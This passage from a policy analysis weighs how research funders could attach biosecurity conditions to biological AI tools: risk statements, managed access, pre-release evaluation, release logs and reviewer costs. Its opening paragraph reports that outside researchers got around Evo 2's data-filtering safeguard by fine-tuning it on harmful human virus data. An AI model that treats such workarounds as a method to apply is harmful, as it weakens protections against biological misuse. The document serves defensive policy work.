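How well a safeguard works depends heavily on how the developer releases the tool. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, then released the weights. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers got around this safeguard by fine-tuning the model on data from 110 harmful human viruses. The fine-tuned model was only modestly good at identifying SARS-CoV-2 variants that evade immunity, so the filtering may still have made misuse harder. But if a funder had required only data filtering, outsiders could still have partly undone the safeguard. If the developers had kept the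 weights on their own server, outsiders would have needed their permission to fine-tune the model.

Counting protected tools can exaggerate what the conditions achieve. Three of the eight developers might have added safeguards anyway, in which case the conditions account for only five. An attacker also needs only one good tool, so protecting a model does little if an equally capable one is available without restrictions. But the eight protected tools might include the most dangerous ones, which have no good substitute, and protecting those would be worth more than protecting 50 low-risk tools.

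### Developers whom pledges miss

Grant conditions apply to all grantees, including those who haven't signed voluntary commitments. Nearly all the models in Epoch's database appeared after the March 2024 commitments on protein design, and 98.6% of those that weren't frontier language models had no documented safeguard. The commitments cover only meaningful risks, so most of these models may have complied, but the figures give little reason to think that pledges alone have made safeguards common. A research council could get every group it funds to write a risk assessment by refusing to consider applications without one.

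Frontier language models have by far the highest rate of safeguards, yet they come mostly from large companies that don't depend on research grants. Those companies have their own safety policies and face attention from governments and the press. Grant conditions are therefore not the only way to make developers act, and for large companies they are probably not the best one. They make more sense for small academic groups, which have no safety department and rarely get such attention.

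Grant conditions leave a bigger gap among foreign developers. The United States and China together account for most of the models in Epoch's database, and a Chinese group with Chinese funding has no reason to follow Wellcome's or NIH's rules. The 57 tools in the index came from 24 countries, so even if every American and British funder adopted a condition, it would miss some of them.

International funding narrows this gap a little. CEPI and Wellcome support scientists in many countries, and of the models for which Epoch had data on organizations, about 29% had collaborators from more than one country. If one partner's funder restricts the release of a model's weights, the foreign partners must comply too. The US ban on funding research with foreign "entities of concern" could weaken this effect, because it would end some joint projects through which an American funder might have influenced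 a foreign group's model.

### Would developers move to a less demanding funder?

Strict conditions could send developers to other funders. If one foundation requires managed access and another funds the same work without asking about misuse, a group that wants to publish its model's weights will prefer the second. The first foundation then loses a good project, and the group still publishes the weights.

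Whether developers switch funders to avoid a condition depends on how burdensome it is compared with finding other money. Writing a risk statement might take a few days, whereas a new grant application can take months and may well fail, so few scientists would switch to avoid the statement. Many groups would look for other funding if they had to run a server and vet users for ten years, unless the funder paid for it. Developers are therefore most likely to avoid the conditions that protect best against misuse of a finished model, which is another reason for funders to cover the costs.

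Money is also getting scarcer in American universities. Teran reports that federal funding cuts have left some laboratories able to continue existing work but not to start anything new. These laboratories may accept conditions they would once have refused, or they may turn to companies, which could offer money and computing with no biosecurity terms.

The Compact has only three signatories, so a developer who wants to avoid their conditions can still go to nearly any other funder in the world. Supporters can reply that developers would gain little by moving if all the main funders asked the same questions and required similar safeguards. Applicants would also have less work, because they could reuse one risk assessment. This is a good argument for a shared minimum, but it would take more than three signatories to provide one.

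Only a small number of tools are dangerous enough to justify strict conditions, so it might be enough to persuade the funders that support those few to adopt a shared minimum. RAND is building an observatory that will assess new tools as they appear and a calculator that developers can use to rate their own models. Funders could ask every applicant for the calculator's result, although RAND warns that it won't be a safety certificate. RAND plans to publish only summaries of the observatory's assessments and to reserve the details for trusted government audiences. A private foundation wouldn't know whether its own grantees had built one of the Red tools unless RAND also gave vetted funders access.

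## Is there evidence that such conditions work, and what do they cost?

No published study appears to have measured whether biosecurity conditions change what developers of biological AI tools build or release. NTI expects the Compact to make funders less likely to support unduly risky research and to give scientists strong incentives to follow good practice. It presented this prediction as a "theory of change" in its slides for the National Academies workshop. CEPI's AI form and the US policy both date from 2026, so few projects, if any, can have gone from application to release under them.

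A forum post, *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, points out that nobody has a robust answer to how well a model would handle viruses if its developers had never trained it on viral sequences. A funder that requires grantees to filter viral sequences out of their training data therefore doesn't know how much safety this adds.

The closest evidence is indirect and comes from earlier reviews of laboratory research and surveys of the scientists who do it. In the laboratory reviews, a funder considers misuse before it pays a biologist, which makes them a closer comparison than the impact statements that machine-learning conferences have required from authors or the data sharing that many funders require from grantees.

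### What earlier reviews caught

In December 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced an extra review for proposals involving "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens that could cause a pandemic because researchers have made them more transmissible or more virulent. NIH had to refer such proposals to the department and could not fund them if the department refused. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists the only four projects that went through the process:

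- NIH funded two projects referred in 2018, and the changes that reviewers wanted became terms of the awards.
- It funded a project referred in 2019 only after removing the work on enhanced pathogens.
- It funded no part of a project referred in 2024.

The reviewers therefore changed or stopped every project that reached them, which is good evidence that a funder will use its power over risky laboratory work. But few projects reached them. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, reports that the low number surprised people who had helped develop the policy. He compares it with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of the 361 who answered (17%) said their institution did research that might generate such pathogens. Several respondents may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition.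 If they understood it correctly, most of this research was escaping review.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at a broader category. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that from December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins listed in the dual-use policies. HHS agencies told other federal officials about the risks they had found and the safeguards they had chosen, but did not publish most of this information. GAO recommended that HHS release the outcomes, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

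The count of four may also understate what the review achieved. At the NIH institute that funds most infectious disease research, a committee looks at proposals before any are referred to the department, and applicants can drop or modify the risky part rather than have it referred. The count would leave out such changes, even though they would be successes for the policy.

Older records also show reviewers finding very little. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collected figures from journals and from Wellcome. The Spectator's *Anthony Fauci discussed dual-use research in 2012 Senate hearing* quotes an inventory of US government research that Fauci, then head of the same NIH institute, described to senators.

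| What reviewers looked at | Period | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| US grants and contracts held by outside researchers | Reported in 2012 | 381 | 10 |
| US government's in-house projects | Reported in 2012 | 404 | 0 |
| Applications to Wellcome | To the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 |
| Applications to Wellcome | 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 |
| Sample of papers sent to the American Society for Microbiology's journals | After 2003 | 16,000 | 3 |
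| Biology papers sent to Nature's publisher | 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 | 28 |

Wellcome decided that none of its first three cases was a concern on balance, and it turned down the other two for scientific reasons. Nature's publisher rejected none of its 28 papers over concerns about misuse. A later presentation to the National Academies put dual-use research of concern at under 0.3% of the NIH institute's $4.4 billion 2015 budget, or less than about $13 million.

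These low numbers could mean that very little research was dangerous or that reviewers were poor at spotting it. Rappert attributes them partly to how reviewers identify and describe concerns, and he notes that little is published about the outcomes. RAND's index, which rated 13 of 57 leading biological AI tools as high concern, gives AI funders a rough benchmark that the earlier reviewers lacked. The share among ordinary grant applications should be far lower, because the index covered some of the most advanced tools. But a funder that supports cutting-edge models of viruses and never flags one has reason to suspect that its form is missing concerns.

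### Can researchers judge their own work?

Risk statements depend on applicants noticing the risk. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, analysed answers that 127 life scientists at one US university gave in early 2022. Participants said how often they considered a certain risk in their own laboratory, and how often a typical scientist in their field should consider it. A participant failed by their own standard if they considered the risk less often than they thought a typical scientist should.

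| Risk | Faculty who met their own standard | Students, postdocs and staff who did | Had formal training on it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laboratory accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 | 70% |
| Deliberate misuse of biological materials | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 | 13% |
| Release of information that others could misuse | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 | 7% |

The groups are very small, so four professors out of six is weak evidence. The result for junior researchers is clearer, since their most common answer was that they had never, or almost never, considered misuse or the release of harmful information. Releasing a model is closest to the last row of the table, and junior researchers do much of the work of building models.

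All the participants worked in laboratories that manipulate DNA or RNA, so the survey's results may not hold for people who only train models. They may do worse, because they have less reason to attend even the biosafety course, or better, because the risks of AI get a lot of attention.

Earlier studies reached similar conclusions. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, from 2014, cites research showing that life scientists in eight countries, including Britain, Kenya and Ukraine, had little awareness of the dual-use threats from their own work. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, from 2018, Swiss scientists rated awareness as low outside pathogen research and parts of synthetic biology. They said this was true of biosafety officers too, which is a problem for funders such as Wellcome that suggest a local biosafety committee as a source of independent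 advice.

In the 2022 survey, 93% of the participants who answered about information release at least slightly agreed that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it. Only seven participants thought career pressures encouraged scientists to think about any of these risks, and most thought the pressures discouraged it. A compulsory question on a grant form gives scientists a career reason to do something they already consider their responsibility, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to do it well.

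*AI and biosecurity* (2024) argues that voluntary risk assessment of new biological models will not be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers lack biosecurity expertise, and there is no standard method. A grant condition makes the assessment mandatory, but these three problems remain.

### Why software is harder to monitor

An inspector can learn little from visiting a modelling group and could easily miss a theft, because copying a model leaves the original in place and unchanged. A funder could examine every server the group owns and still miss a copy on a student's laptop.

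The model can also change after the funder has approved it. A team can add new data, train for a few more days and give the result the same name. When the weights are public, people outside the project can also train the model further, as other researchers did with Evo 2. An assessment applies to one version of a model, so the funder needs to know which version was assessed.

Some risks appear only after release, when people outside the project combine the model with other tools or find uses that its developers never considered. A laboratory accident may leave a sick worker or a broken seal, but misuse of a downloaded model leaves no trace at the university that built it, so the developers can't report it. The grant and its duty to report may also have ended by then.

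Software is easier to check than a dangerous virus in one respect, because a funder can get an exact copy of a model and have several reviewers repeat the same tests on it. Sending virus samples to that many reviewers would be too risky. The funder can also record a checksum, a short code calculated from a file, to easily tell whether the group released the same version that the reviewers tested.

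### What a funder could check instead

According to Epstein, NIH funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. The researchers had to stop and tell NIH if any new strain grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. This condition gave both sides a number to check, but NIH depended on the researchers to report when a strain exceeded it.

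A funder could set a similar trigger for a model. The group would run an agreed test on each major version, and if the score passed a limit, the group would stop and call the funder before training further or releasing anything. Choosing the test is difficult. In December 2024 the Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins found very few public methods for evaluating the risks of biological AI models. It did find one promising approach, in which the developers of the protein model ESM3 reused an existing performance benchmark as a safety evaluation. This is cheap, and a small university group could copy it.

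An outside evaluation before release is the most informative check a funder can ask for, because the evaluator examines the finished model rather than a description of it. If the research group wants to publish the weights, the evaluator should also test whether the safeguards still work after retraining.

A release log costs almost nothing. For each version, the group would record the date, checksum, training data, evaluation result and who received the weights. The funder could compare the log with public repositories in a few minutes. A log makes it easier to notice careless releases and to prove that a statement was false, but it can't reveal a secret copy.

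A milestone payment gives the group a reason to deliver both the evaluation and the log. On a $500,000 grant, the funder might hold back 10%, or $50,000, until it receives them. The funder should pay for a completed evaluation whatever the result, and decide about release separately. If the money depended on a clean result, the group would look for a lenient evaluator. Even a well-designed payment is a weak restraint on a startup that could earn far more than $50,000 by releasing early.

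Spot checks would help with all of these. In 2023, the Institute for Progress proposed transparent audits of universities, with anonymised findings in a public repository so that other institutions could learn from them. It also proposed making universities, rather than lead scientists, responsible for identifying dual-use research. For AI projects, this would make sense only where the university has someone who understands models.

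### The case against more paperwork

Critics reasonably complain that these conditions are a burden, but they have few figures to support this. Nobody seems to have properly estimated how much money or research universities lose because of dual-use reviews.

Delay is the most obvious drawback. Two of the four projects that HHS reviewed lost funding for their risky experiments in October 2014, when the government paused such work, and got it back only in 2019. Most of that wait came from the pause rather than the review. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a RAND working paper that was not peer reviewed, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) blame slow and opaque review for the small number of projects that go through it. Even a six-month wait could matter more in AI than in virology, because a rival group may publish a better model in the meantime.

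Such conditions also add paperwork. Under the 2024 US policy, universities had to confirm that a review committee had examined the project and state which of two risk categories it fell into, according to COGR, an association of research institutions. They had to do this even for projects in neither category. One scientist in the 2022 survey feared that science would lose its open ethos in "mazes of senseless bureaucracy". On average, though, participants rated the burden of dealing with the risk of accidents at 2.5 and of deliberate misuse at 2.7, on a scale from 1 (no burden) to 5 (a great deal).

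Qualified reviewers are also scarce. A good one needs to understand machine learning, the biology and how someone might misuse it. If every funder introduced an AI review next year, they would compete for the same few people.

The cost of an evaluation would burden small groups most, because it doesn't shrink with the grant. If an evaluation cost $30,000, an invented figure, it would take 3% of a $1 million award and 30% of a $100,000 one. Groups in poorer countries often work with smaller awards and may have no specialist nearby, so a requirement for independent advice that takes a week to meet in Boston could take months elsewhere. This is a serious objection for an international funder like CEPI, which wants those groups to take part.

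### How much of the burden can funders avoid?

Funders can probably avoid most of the burden if they ask about risks early and briefly. Greene and colleagues found that scientists expected considering the risks of releasing information to be least burdensome while designing a project, with an average score of 2.4, compared with 2.6 during data collection and 3.3 during writing and publication. A model's training data are also easiest to change at the start of a project.

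Greene and colleagues recommend asking everyone a few simple questions and giving more attention to the few projects that need it. They point to the Dual-Use Quickscan, a public checklist from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office, and expect the large majority of projects to pass easily.

Funders can also wait until they have a shortlist before asking for assessments, as NTI's guidance suggests. NIH planned to do this under the 2024 policy. Universities would have sent in their assessments at the "Just-in-Time" stage, when NIH asks applicants it may fund for extra documents, instead of with every proposal.

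An example with invented numbers illustrates the savings. A funder receives 1,000 applications and shortlists 200, of which ten need a full review. A checklist takes 15 minutes per application, and a full review takes 20 hours.

| Approach | Hours of work |
|---|---:|
| Full review of every application | 20,000 |
| Full review of the shortlist | 4,000 |
| Checklist for the shortlist, then ten full reviews | 250 |

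The last approach needs only 50 hours for the checklists and 200 for the reviews. But it works only if the checklist identifies the right ten projects, and a checklist limited to laboratory work would miss every purely computational project.

Funders can pay the remaining costs. The Institute for Progress suggested that universities needing help could request a separate budget line for dual-use oversight in their grants. NTI wants funders to provide cheap hosting, and CEPI and Wellcome already offer some money for managing risk. Treating safety as part of the research budget is not new. *Risk Evaluation for Identification and Intervention in Dual Use Research of Concern* (Jones, DeMenno and colleagues, 2016) describes software built to help a funder choose a set of projects and safeguards within a fixed budget, weighing benefits against risks. But a funder that pays for ten evaluations may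 have to turn down a project it would otherwise have supported.

Evaluations may get cheaper too. Large studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous work are expensive and go out of date when the next model appears. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a blog post, suggests using one such study to find cheap tests that predict its results, then running only those tests on later models. The post is about chatbots, and nobody has yet shown that the method would work for a protein model.

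### Who should assess the risk?

The developers, the funder and an outside evaluator could each do the job. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, because no study has compared the three on the same set of AI projects.

| | Cost | Independence | Likelihood of catching a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Low: hours of the applicant's time | None | Low for unfamiliar risks, better for obvious ones |
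| Review by the funder | Moderate: trained staff or paid experts | Partial, because the funder wants good projects to go ahead | Moderate before the award, low afterwards unless it tests the model |
| Third-party evaluation | High: specialist time and computing | Highest, if the funder chooses and pays the evaluator | Highest for the finished version, but limited by the available tests |

Self-assessment is cheap enough to require from everyone, and developers know more about their model than anyone else, but they also have the strongest reason to think it harmless. The process Atanda and colleagues designed for RAND relies heavily on researchers' own judgement, but they accept that self-regulation can fall short and add an independent review body.

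Funders are more detached than developers, but they sometimes disagree with one another, and even internally. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* describes how NIH decided that a project to modify coronaviruses did not need the extra HHS review, while DARPA, the US military's research agency, rejected the same organisation's proposal for similar work. In 2023, GAO found that the HHS framework allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. When NIH had to list potentially dangerous projects in 2025, its infectious disease staff shortened the list using their own assessments. NIH's leadership overruled them and ordered the full list, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered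 for Pause*. These disagreements were about viruses, which scientists have studied for more than a century, and reviewers of AI models have much less knowledge to draw on.

An outside evaluator can't help much at the application stage, because there is no model to test yet. It becomes useful later, when the funder's original review is out of date. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, test biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. That could give university groups an evaluator they don't have to pay for, although CSIS warns that proposed budget cuts threaten the centre.

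The funder should use all three, but not on every project. Every applicant would complete a short self-assessment, the funder would review the shortlisted projects that raised a concern, and an outside evaluator would test the few risky models before release. The funder should also review a random sample of the applications that declared no risk. If 500 applicants declared no risk and the funder checked 50 of them, finding two clear mistakes would suggest roughly 20 in the whole group. This estimate would be crude, but none of the earlier reviews produced an estimate at all.
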